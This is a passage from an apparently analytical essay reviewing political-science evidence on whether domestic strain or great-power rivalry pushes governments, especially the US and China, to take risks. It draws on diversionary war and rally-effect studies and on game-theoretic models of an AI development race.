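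One reason for insecure leaders to be careful, even if they are likely to lose office anyway, is that how they lose it affects what happens to them afterwards. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, tracked what happened to leaders in the year after they left office, covering 1919 to 2003. Of those who left by the normal rules, such as losing an election or retiring, only 8% suffered exile, prison or death. Of those removed by coups, revolts or other irregular means, 80% did (41% exile, 22% prison and 18% death). Defeat abroad had little effect on the risk of a normal exit but greatly raised the risk of an irregular one.

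A prime minister who expects to lose the next election can look forward to a safe retirement. Losing a war puts that retirement at risk, while winning one only slightly improves the chance of re-election. Such a leader has more to lose than the leader in the simple version of the gambling-for-resurrection argument.

A ruler who fears a coup is in a different position. Take one who seized power in a regime that is neither a full autocracy nor a democracy. Goemans estimates that this ruler's chance of being forced out within five years depends on foreign policy roughly as follows:

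| What the ruler does in the first year | Chance of being forced out within five years |
|---|---|
| Stays at peace | 33% |
| Starts a crisis short of war and wins | 19% |
| Starts a crisis short of war and loses | 37% |
| Starts a war and loses | 62% |

Starting a crisis appeals to this ruler as long as it doesn't become a war. A crisis can keep the generals busy, and a ruler can even use a war to get rid of them. Goemans describes how Idi Amin of Uganda sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 to pursue his own mutinous soldiers.

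The 2003 finding therefore needs narrowing. In a later book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect to leave office by normal means have little to gain from conflict, while those who expect to be removed by force have little to lose. Strain makes the first group cautious but may make the second gamble. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* adds a formal model in which leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences. By that logic, rivals should find it easier to negotiate with a country that lets leaders who lose office live in peace.

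However, the fear of losing office can restrain democratic leaders only if they are able to run again, as Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015) show in a theoretical paper on peace between democracies and autocracies. An American president in a second term should feel that fear least.

Whether fear of punishment makes leaders cautious also depends on the kind of failure they risk. If an AI system that the government rushed into use failed in public, voters could blame the president much as they would for a lost battle. Falling behind in AI is more like losing a crisis than losing a war, and a ruler worried about a coup could probably survive it. Fear of punishment therefore gives elected leaders a reason to test systems before using them, but does much less to restrain a ruler who fears his own army.

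### Declining powers that cut back

The closing-window argument holds that a country whose prospects are shrinking will act before it is too late. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, looked at what great powers did after they had lost ground. They counted a power as being in acute decline if another great power's share of world economic output overtook its own and stayed ahead for at least five years. They found 18 such cases since 1870.

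Declining powers usually retrenched, cutting their commitments abroad to fit their means. According to MacDonald and Parent's Belfer Center policy brief, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining powers did so, and war broke out around the time another power overtook them in between one and four cases. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years their armies shrank by 0.8% while those of other great powers grew by 2.1%, and their military spending rose by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others. Powers in steep decline also signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average great power, which let them pass some of the burden to others. The faster a power fell, the more it cut back, whereas if decline made states desperate, the fastest-falling powers should have taken the largest risks.

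MacDonald and Parent attribute this restraint to the fact that a state that pretends to be stronger than it is will lose out to more disciplined rivals. Their book *Twilight of the Titans* similarly argues that a declining power defeats its own purpose by fighting a preventive war. The book covers 16 cases of decline, according to Hot Air's *Managing American decline* (2018).

The evidence that retrenchment works is thin. Six of the 15 powers that may have retrenched later regained their rank, and none of the other three did. But even if retrenchment had no effect on recovery, there would be about a 27% chance that all six recoveries fell among the 15. The counts also depend heavily on the definition of retrenchment, which is why some are wide ranges, such as 11 to 15. And a power can lose a place in the rankings to a neighbour that has long been almost its equal, which may not frighten anyone.

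Beckley could accept most of these findings, since he also thinks that declining powers tend to retrench. His peaking powers have slowed down but need not have been overtaken. The two accounts are compatible if the dangerous period comes after a country's growth slows but before it is overtaken. China in the 2020s would then be in Beckley's group, and MacDonald and Parent's findings would be more relevant to the United States, which they expected to cut its military spending and stay out of foreign disputes. Great powers might also be cautious in decline because they had already gambled, and a count that starts when they are overtaken would leave out those gambles.

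A country can also fall in the rankings without social strain, because a faster-growing rival can overtake it while its own people are prosperous and calm. Retrenchment is caution about troops and allies, and a state can retrench and still move hastily on AI. A government that wants fewer soldiers may buy more automated weapons to replace them.

### Who resists new technology

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a theory called "creative insecurity" that deals directly with technology. Innovation takes wealth and power from some groups and gives them to others, and Georgia Tech quotes Taylor as saying that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". Owners of old industries ask for protection, workers strike, and regions compete for research money. A serious foreign threat can overcome this resistance, because even the losers may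 accept new technology if the alternative is defeat. Taylor therefore expects less innovation in countries where domestic tensions outweigh foreign threats.

If Taylor is right, riots and mass unemployment should slow a national AI programme. People who expect AI to take their jobs are losers in his sense, and a government that already fears them has a strong reason to listen. China, for example, limits AI with rules to protect jobs, even though it also wants to lead in the technology.

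In a 2018 talk, Taylor compared countries' innovation rates between 1975 and 1995 with the level of military threat around them, on a scale from no military action to war. Countries under greater threat tended to innovate more. His signs of domestic tension include strikes and economic inequality, both of which he expects to be lower where the foreign threat dominates. Glimpse of the Book's *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), a review of Taylor's book, praises it for testing the theory with several methods.

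The correlations in the talk are modest, none higher than 0.35, so by that measure foreign threat could account for at most about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries. Help from allies may also explain the link. A state facing a dangerous neighbour often gets money, weapons and technical help from a powerful ally, which would raise its innovation rate even if its domestic politics stayed the same. And a correlation between foreign threat and innovation doesn't show that domestic tension reduces innovation, which is the half of the theory that matters here.

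The theory is also hard to apply to countries such as China and the United States, which each face a strong rival and serious divisions at home. Unless someone can weigh one against the other, the theory fits any outcome. Leaders can also shift the balance by exaggerating the foreign threat, which may persuade people who lose out from AI to accept it. A government has the most reason to do this when those people are angry.

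Taylor's theory is mostly about how much a country innovates, not how carefully. A strained government might build less AI and also test it less.

### Jobs before laboratories

Strain also affects budgets. Unemployment benefits, food subsidies and police pay bring results within months, and a government that cuts them during a crisis can expect trouble almost at once. Research into advanced AI may take ten years to bring results, or never bring any. When tax revenue falls, a government that wants to survive should protect benefits, subsidies and police pay, and delay AI research.

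An insecure leader also has less reason to care about distant rewards. Suppose an AI programme will take eight years to produce anything useful. A leader with a 5% chance of losing office each year has a 66% chance of still being in office when it does. If the annual risk is 25%, that chance falls to 10%, and most of the credit would probably go to a successor. A strained government should therefore prefer diffusion to frontier development, because diffusion could bring growth and better services fairly soon.

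This argument is weaker in the United States, where private companies pay for most frontier AI. A federal budget shortfall wouldn't stop them, though a recession that frightened their investors might. Spending less also doesn't necessarily make an AI programme safer. A ministry that has to cut its programme may start with testing and evaluation, because preventing accidents earns little public credit. The programme would then be smaller but more dangerous for its size.

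Governments can also present AI as the answer to unemployment. Data centres, power stations and chip factories give work to builders and electricians, and ministers can open them in front of cameras. A government that was going to borrow for roads and bridges could borrow for these instead, so AI spending would rise in a recession. An eight-year research programme would then produce jobs in its first year. AI is still not a very good stimulus, because chips take a large share of the money and a country that imports them creates jobs elsewhere. Most of the construction work ends when the buildings are finished, and the systems inside may then replace office workers, but a leader with an election in two years may care mainly about the construction.

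## The case that the rivalry itself matters more

A government with low unemployment and a contented public might still rush a dangerous AI system into use if it were a few months behind a rival it feared. On this view, the risks a state takes depend mainly on its race position (whether it is ahead or behind, and by how much), its enmity (how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be) and what its leaders believe the rival is doing. Domestic strain matters only if it changes one of these.

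Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe. Great uncertainty is ordinarily a reason to wait and learn more before investing. The paper attributes the haste to the danger that a rival will move first. The two countries have very different domestic troubles, so the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the race. But both also have large technology companies that hope for enormous profits, so their common haste doesn't prove that rivalry is behind it.

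### When a laggard cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a powerful new technology. In every round, each state may gain technical knowledge, so a state that starts behind can catch up. Each state then chooses whether to deploy the technology or wait, in which case it may learn to use the technology safely. A state that deploys may win at once, achieve nothing, or cause a disaster that harms both states. It can deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better, which is safer.

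In the model, the winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The model doesn't include voters, unemployment or a leader's hold on office.

A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows what drives it. Let w be the laggard's chance of eventually winning if it waits, s the chance that deploying now wins the race, and d the chance that deploying causes a disaster. Waiting costs the laggard e × (1 − w) on average. Deploying settles the race with probability s + d, which spares the laggard that expected loss, but it brings a probability d of losing 1. The laggard therefore deploys when

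e × (1 − w) × (s + d) > d.

The table applies this rule with invented numbers.

| Laggard's position | Wins per 100 attempts | Disasters per 100 attempts | Chance of winning by waiting | Deploys if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2 | 10 | 0% | 0.83 |
| Close behind | 30 | 10 | 20% | 0.31 |
| Level, with a safer design | 39 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 |

A laggard that is far behind gives up unless it thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster. A laggard that is close behind cuts corners if it thinks losing is about a third as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues reach the same result in the full model: the laggard gambles when enmity is high and it is fairly close to the leader, and otherwise holds back until it catches up.

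Catching up can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the level of enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a laggard that is close behind accepts a 10% risk of disaster in each attempt, but once level it can get the same performance from a design it understands better, at a risk of 1%. If enmity is only 0.2, the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys the safer design once it is level, so catching up adds a small risk.

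Safety research can also backfire. At an enmity of 0.25, the laggard that is close behind waits, because a 10% chance of disaster is slightly too high. If its engineers cut the chance to 7%, and the disasters they prevent become successes, the laggard deploys, and the risk it creates in that round rises from zero to 7%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It occurs only where states are not already using their most dangerous systems, and safer designs reduce the risk where they are.

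### Whether a close race is the dangerous kind

Other models suggest that states take the most risk when they are nearly level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large gain in the chance of winning. In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close drastically cut safety to win. On balance, races are usually less risky when information is open than when it is secret.

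That finding bears on a dispute in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be steadier. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries neglect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result gives Kreps some support on openness but doesn't show that going faster is safe.

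Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both get −C if someone loses control of the system. A racing state moves faster than a pausing one, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, an estimate they base on surveys of AI researchers.

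Suppose that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that a small lead in capability counts for a lot. For two states that are exactly level, the formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- If C is above about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

A state that doesn't trust its rival will therefore pause only if a catastrophe would be much worse than victory would be good. Doubt about whether anyone can win the race makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. If W stays at 1 but the states are twice as uncertain about who would win, the threshold drops slightly more.

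The results change when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both states make the same choice, then for values of C between about 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the laggard races, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". So a state can accept a danger that its rival refuses, even though both think the catastrophe would be equally bad.

The result also depends on whether states take the catastrophe into account. In the security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a state's score is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a disaster, so pausing can only lower the score, and both states cut safety to the minimum. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation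 would bring the most growth. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes matters worse, but adding shared dangers that build up over time can make cooperation worthwhile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find two nearly equal rivals dangerous because a little extra speed could decide the race. Stafford and colleagues think such rivals may be safer than a leader and a frustrated laggard, because a state that has caught up knows more about what it is building. Much depends on how the laggard catches up, since a state that copies or steals a finished model may gain the capability without learning what its own research would probably have taught it about safety.

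*The IAEA Solution*, another model of competition over dangerous technology, suggests a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that when the prize is large, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate.

### An experiment with paid participants

These models show how a rational state would behave if the assumptions held. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which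 each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, which was split in a tie.

Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices they had made, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe every time.

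In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, players would have done far better if both had chosen Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and average about 99 units, even in the 90% group. The rules themselves gave players a strong reason to get slightly ahead and to match a rival who had done so.

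Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that each person's taste for risk, measured beforehand, would predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after registering the study.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

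The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

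These were all exploratory findings about individuals, so they are much weaker evidence about governments than a confirmed prediction would have been. Disasters in the experiment hurt only the player who caused them, whereas the race models centre on a shared danger. The rivalry was the same in every group, so the experiment can't show whether a fiercer rivalry makes people take more risks. No player could lose an office, so it also can't show whether rivalry matters more than domestic strain.

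The result on tastes for risk suggests that people can race recklessly without being reckless by nature, which fits the view that the race itself creates the pressure. But it provides little evidence on whether strain could change a leader's willingness to take risks, because Fernández Domingos and Han measured each person's taste for risk only once, before the game.

### Challengers and incumbents

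Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued in their 2023 Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that challengers often accept far more risk than established powers because they want to correct what they see as an imbalance. If they are right, we should expect China to take more risks with AI than the United States for as long as it believes it is behind.

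None of the historical examples in Drexel and Kelley's essay shows a challenger accepting a risk that an incumbent had refused. The essay cites the Great Leap Forward (Mao's industrial drive, which led to famine), the one-child policy, and a rocket that crashed into a Chinese town in 1996 during a rush into the commercial satellite business. All three were dangerous attempts to hurry. The Great Leap Forward and the satellite rush were also partly competitions with foreigners; Mao, for example, wanted to overtake Britain in steel production.

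Much of Drexel and Kelley's case rests on domestic causes. They argue that the Chinese government suppresses news of disasters to protect itself from criticism, so the public never learns to demand safety, and that officials hide bad news from their superiors. They connect this with a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley again begins with national optimism, a loose safety culture and a record of mismanaged crises. A government that hides accidents because it fears its own people takes risks partly out of insecurity, so the essay supports the importance of domestic politics at least as much as that of race position.

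Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over the previous two years in how people in China's AI sector discussed safety, although CNAS (2025) still called China's AI safety culture more dangerous than that of the United States. The leading country also takes risks. The United States was generally thought to be ahead when its Department of War announced its preference for speed in January 2026.

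### What leaders believe about the race

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. Mueller is mainly concerned with preventive attack, in which one state uses force, sabotage or hacking to stop a rival's progress. A leader who expects the rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may strike even if that expectation is mistaken. Mueller compares this with Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led to a disastrous war, and thinks China's leaders might feel similar desperation if they were about to lose the race decisively.

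Mueller doesn't expect this to happen often. Leaders rarely take large risks knowingly when they go to war, and deterrence usually works. China might also be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results and put them to better use. Small or secret attacks are the more worrying gambles, because they look low-risk and are harder to trace but could still escalate.

Enmity therefore depends partly on what a government thinks the winner could do. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never be confident of destroying all the rival's weapons first. A leader who agrees would see fairly little harm in losing and have less reason to cut corners, while one who expects the winner to have an unbeatable weapon would see losing as almost as bad as a disaster. The two could make opposite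 choices even with the same rival, the same gap and the same unemployment rate.

Companies and politicians can also shape such beliefs at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration. In it, he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but notes that companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because the prospect of dramatic power attracts investment.

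Fear of an AI disaster can even become a reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an argument that the United States should win first and then use its strength to build an international safety regime. The argument assumes that the winner would still care about safety after the race. The plan also gives the rival a reason to speed up, because it may not trust the promise of a safety regime.

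### Where strain enters the models

Race models mostly treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, without elections or protests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, noting that an American party fighting to keep the presidency may favour short-term policies that work against the country's long-term interest.

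Strain can still affect the numbers in these models. The laggard that is close behind in the earlier example deploys if enmity is above 0.31, so it waits if its enmity is 0.25.

Strain could make waiting worse. Suppose each round without a win brings the leader domestic trouble that winning would end. The laggard then deploys if this trouble is more than about a twentieth as bad as a disaster. If enmity were only 0.1, the trouble would have to be more than three times as bad. Strain therefore matters most when rivalry has already brought a state close to gambling.

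Strain could also raise enmity. A government that has blamed its rival for lost jobs may find defeat more humiliating, and an increase in enmity from 0.25 to 0.32 would be enough to change its choice. An insecure leader might also expect the rival's victory to end their career.

A shorter horizon has a less predictable effect. Consider a leading state that has an 80% chance of winning if it waits. It has no reason to deploy a system with a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of immediate victory, however strong its enmity. Now suppose its president expects half of those wins to come after leaving office and considers them as bad as losing the race. The chance of a win the president values falls to 40%, and the president deploys if enmity is above about 0.42. An election can therefore make a front-runner behave like a laggard. But a president who will have left office before a rival wins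 might not care much about that defeat either, in which case the shorter horizon is no reason to gamble.

Strain can also make states less willing to gamble. If budget cuts weakened the laggard's system so that it won only 10 attempts in 100 instead of 30, the enmity needed for a gamble would double, from 0.31 to about 0.63. It would also double if the leader feared public blame so much that a disaster seemed twice as bad. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market. A recession that left AI companies short of money would therefore delay the danger without necessarily reducing it.

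The three positions can all be partly right, because a desperate leader and a cautious one can weigh the same race differently. The positions make different predictions when domestic strain and race position change separately. If unemployment rose in a country that had just taken a comfortable lead, and its government became less careful with AI, rivalry alone would be a poor explanation. Strain would be a poor explanation if a government became less careful soon after a rival's breakthrough while its own country was calm.

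## Whether troubled governments start conflicts abroad

If trouble at home pushes leaders into conflict abroad, troubled governments should start more conflicts than calm ones. Political scientists have tested this since the early 1960s, mostly with statistics and sometimes with the records of particular wars. Their work is the largest body of evidence on whether strain makes leaders gamble.

### How the statistical tests work

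A typical study uses yearly data on countries or pairs of countries. It measures how much trouble a government had at home, using indicators such as the number of riots and strikes, the inflation rate or the leader's approval rating. It also records whether the government started a militarized dispute, which is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another. The researcher then estimates how much more likely a dispute becomes as trouble increases, after allowing for factors such as the distance between the two countries' capitals, the countries' relative power and the number of years since they last clashed.

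In the data, each pair of countries usually appears twice per year. For example, one row treats Argentina as the possible initiator against Chile, and the other reverses the roles. This lets researchers see whether threats are associated with trouble in the country making them or in the country being threatened. Many studies compare each year's disputes with the previous year's domestic trouble to make sure that the trouble came first.

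Results depend heavily on which pairs of countries a study includes. Bolivia and Finland have nothing to fight over, so their decades of peace are no evidence of how their leaders respond to riots. Some researchers therefore keep only pairs that share a border or include a major power, and others keep only long-standing rivals or countries with an unresolved claim against each other.

The outcome studied is also milder than the phrase "diversionary war" suggests. Sending a warship towards a disputed island counts as a militarized dispute, and few disputes become wars. A show of force against a weak neighbour is hardly a gamble, because it is unlikely to end very badly. Even a firm link between unrest and disputes would therefore be only modest evidence that strain makes leaders reckless.

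### American presidents

Much of the early work was about the United States, which has good polling data and forces stationed worldwide. In *The President and the Political Use of Force*, Ostrom and Job (1986) modelled the president as having limited attention and following a fairly simple rule to decide whether to use force. They found that the president's approval rating helped explain these decisions, and other scholars began to argue that presidents had a rational incentive to use force for domestic benefit.

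Morgan and Bickers (1992) refined the idea in *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force*, arguing that leaders worry most about losing the people who keep them in power, and that leaders who want a diversion will usually choose something short of war. Using American data from 1953 to 1976, they found strong support for a link between the use of force and the president's standing among members of his own party.

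Four years later James Meernik and Peter Waterman called the diversionary president a myth. They looked at the occasions between 1953 and 1988 when a president had an opportunity to use force, and found almost no connection between conditions at home and the decision. Murray (2017), in *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, cites later studies on both sides:

| Source of the president's trouble | Studies finding a link with the use of force | Studies finding none |
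|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | 4 | 4 |
| Approaching election | 1 | 4 |
| Weak economy | 4 | 2 |

This list is incomplete, and counting studies is a crude way to weigh them, but the list does show how easily the answer changes. Karl DeRouen's 1995 study linked the use of force to approval ratings but not to the economy, and his 2000 study linked it to the economy but not to approval ratings. Murray adds that case studies of particular American interventions have not produced a convincing example of diversion either.

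Of the three, the economy has the strongest evidence behind it. In *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis*, Zhang (2024) goes further and calls the evidence robust that major powers use more force when inflation and unemployment rise. That would matter here, since the AI race is between major powers. But a recession can affect foreign policy even when leaders aren't trying to distract voters. A president might, for example, be quicker to protect oil supplies or trade routes during a recession, and a correlation between recessions and deployments isn't enough to distinguish that motive from diversion.

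### Rivals and open quarrels

A leader can divert the public with a foreign quarrel only if one is available, so studies that cover more countries have tried to account for opportunity. Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins, whose 2004 study Zhang describes, separated pairs of rival states from other pairs. Long-standing rivals gave troubled leaders many openings for a dispute. Between states that weren't rivals, more turmoil at home went with fewer disputes.

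Kyle Haynes reached a nearly opposite result in 2017, according to Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?*. Leaders who want to rally the public would be expected to pick a familiar enemy, preferably one nearby. Haynes found that governments facing riots, strikes and demonstrations tended to avoid their traditional adversaries and were more likely to pick targets stronger than themselves. This fits a leader trying to prove competence, as in gambling for resurrection, better than one trying to arouse hatred of an old enemy. Provoking a stronger state is risky, so the finding supports the first position more directly than a count of disputes does. The Digest goes too far in treating it as proof of the leader's motive, because the same pattern would appear if strong states were pressing troubled ones and the troubled ones were resisting.

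*Deciding to Divert* (Feeney, 2012) considers three alternatives to diversion, which are repression, concessions and resignation. Institutions affect how easy each of these is, so they should also affect how often leaders choose diversion. Feeney tested this on pairs of states from 1946 to 2000, distinguishing democracies, personal dictatorships, military regimes and single-party states. The data did not support the main prediction about regime type. When Feeney added rivalry, using data up to 1992, two of four further predictions received limited support. The effect of unrest varied between regimes, but the pattern did not fit the theory neatly.

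### A dangerous middle

If Coser and Mayer were right, diversion should be most common under moderate strain, and Zhang set out to test this.

Zhang's data cover claims over land, sea areas and rivers from 1962 to 2001, mostly in the Americas and Western Europe. Every pair of states in the data had an unresolved claim, so every government had some opportunity to escalate. Of the 5,780 rows, 343 (about 6%) contained a new militarized dispute over the claim. For each country and year, Zhang added up eight kinds of event: demonstrations, general strikes, riots, purges, government crises, guerrilla or terrorist campaigns, assassinations and revolutions.

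A model that assumed a straight-line relationship showed no effect of turmoil. When Zhang allowed the relationship to curve, the chance of starting a dispute rose by about half as turmoil rose from 0 to 30 events, peaked at around 40, and was lower at 80 than at 0. If a calm government starts a dispute in 6 years out of 100, a government with 30 events would start one in about 9. That is a noticeable increase, but most troubled governments would still not start a dispute in most years.

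The evidence for the bend is weak. It barely passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and only in the easier, one-sided form. Under the ordinary two-sided test, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Some of the reported effects also don't match the published coefficients. Zhang reports that the chance of a dispute falls by 80% as the number of events rises from 30 to 80, but the coefficients imply a fall of between a third and a half. Zhang didn't adjust the counts for a country's size, so 30 riots and strikes count the same in the United States as in Uruguay.

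The pattern is clearer for the most valuable claims, such as those involving oil or a historic homeland. In the 622 rows that concern them, the coefficients imply that the chance of a dispute doubles at about 10 events and returns to its starting level at about 20. This suggests that unrest matters most when a state already cares a great deal about the claim, but these rows are a small part of the data and the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

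Zhang then separated the kinds of unrest. Demonstrations, strikes and riots had no clear effect on disputes, and neither did guerrilla wars, assassinations and revolutions. Purges and government crises did make disputes more likely, by 40% in a year with seven such events according to Zhang, and by more than double according to the published coefficient. Zhang treats these groups as low, high and moderate unrest respectively, and so as more evidence that moderate unrest is the most dangerous. But a purge is a different kind of trouble from a riot, not just more of it. Zhang also found no sign that the effect of elite unrest was nonlinear.

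A simpler reading is that leaders react to threats from inside the ruling group. That would fit Morgan and Bickers's finding about the president's own party, and Svolik's finding that insiders remove far more dictators than popular uprisings do. It would also mean that mass unemployment, the strain people most often fear from AI, affects foreign conflict mainly if it splits the ruling group.

Zhang offers Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a possible example. There were three purges of the Russian elite in 2021, large protests had followed the arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Vladimir Putin's approval was close to its lowest level. Even if the model is right, unrest would have had only a small effect. Three events of elite unrest would raise the chance of a dispute by roughly 40%, from perhaps 6% to 8 or 9%, and a dispute in the model could be anything from a threat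 to an invasion.

### Why the results conflict

Statistics on disputes could understate the effect of insecurity because foreign governments may avoid provoking insecure leaders, which political scientists call strategic conflict avoidance. Suppose a secure leader turns 10% of provocations into disputes and an insecure one turns 30%. If a neighbour provokes the secure leader ten times in a century but the insecure one only three times, the secure leader starts one dispute on average and the insecure leader 0.9. The statistics would show almost no effect of insecurity, even though the insecure leader was three times as likely to turn a provocation into a dispute.

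Foreign conflict can also cause domestic unrest by raising prices, bringing conscription and leading an enemy to arm rebels. Comparing disputes with the previous year's unrest only partly separates cause from effect, because quarrels between states can last more than a year and the earlier unrest may have come from the same quarrel. Chiozza and Goemans tried to separate the two effects and found that insecure leaders started fewer crises.

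Studies measure domestic trouble in different ways. Inflation, riots and a fall in the polls threaten different people and call for different responses, so a study that uses only one of them may miss the kind of trouble that matters, and a study that combines them may hide its effect. Researchers also disagree about whether to count wars, disputes, or deployments without fighting. With so many measures, samples and periods to choose from, some results would be statistically significant even if leaders never used foreign conflict as a diversion, and journals have usually been more willing to publish significant results than null ones.

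Zhang attributes the conflicting findings to most researchers' assumption that the relationship between unrest and disputes is a straight line. If disputes do rise with unrest and then fall, a study of mostly calm countries will find a positive effect, a study of mostly chaotic countries a negative one, and a study of a mixture may find none. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that disputes rise and then fall is still too weak to show that it explains sixty years of disagreement.

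Murray doubts that diversion is a complete myth, but suggests that it is rare. It requires a believable quarrel, a leader desperate enough to accept the risk and willing to endanger citizens for personal gain, and a legislature or ruling group that doesn't stop it. Leaders also have easier ways to distract the public. If all this is right, diversion would be hard to detect in statistics covering thousands of ordinary years, and a null result would give little reassurance about the few years in which it happened.

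### What a rally is worth

The reward for diversion is supposed to be the rally effect, and researchers have measured it many times, at least in the United States. Early studies put the average rise in a president's approval at five to seven percentage points, but they relied on famous crises that a researcher could remember. Later ones started from complete lists of events. Murray reports their averages:

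| Events studied | Period | Average change in the president's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Major deployments of force without combat | 1950–84 | 0 points |
| Well-publicized deployments during a crisis | 1950–84 | 2 to 3 points |
| 41 international crises | 1950–85 | 1.4 points |
| Militarized disputes during a crisis, with no war already under way | 1933–92 | 3.5 points |

William Baker and John Oneal, who produced the last figure, thought that a president could hope to gain five points at most. They found that only full-scale wars, which were 2% of their cases, reliably brought large rallies. The largest rally on record followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls jumped from 51% to 86%, but that was a response to an attack on the United States, not to a conflict the president chose to start.

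Foreign crises don't always rally the public behind a leader. The American president's approval fell after North Korea seized a US ship in 1968 but rose after Cambodia seized one in 1975. One explanation is that the public follows the lead of opposition politicians. In a sudden crisis, the president has most of the information, rival politicians keep quiet, and voters hear little except the official account. The rally fades as rivals resume their criticism. Patriotism also seems to matter, mainly when people think the whole country is in danger.

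Rallies are least dependable for the leaders who most need them. Suppose a president has 44% approval and needs 48% on election day. An average rally of 3.5 points isn't enough. A best-case rally of five points would be, but if it shrinks by a fifth each month, it will be down to four points after one month and about three after two. The crisis would therefore have to begin no more than a month before the election. Voters might well notice that timing, and Michael Colaresi's research suggests that they rally less when a president has an obvious personal reason to want a crisis, such as an approaching election or a scandal.

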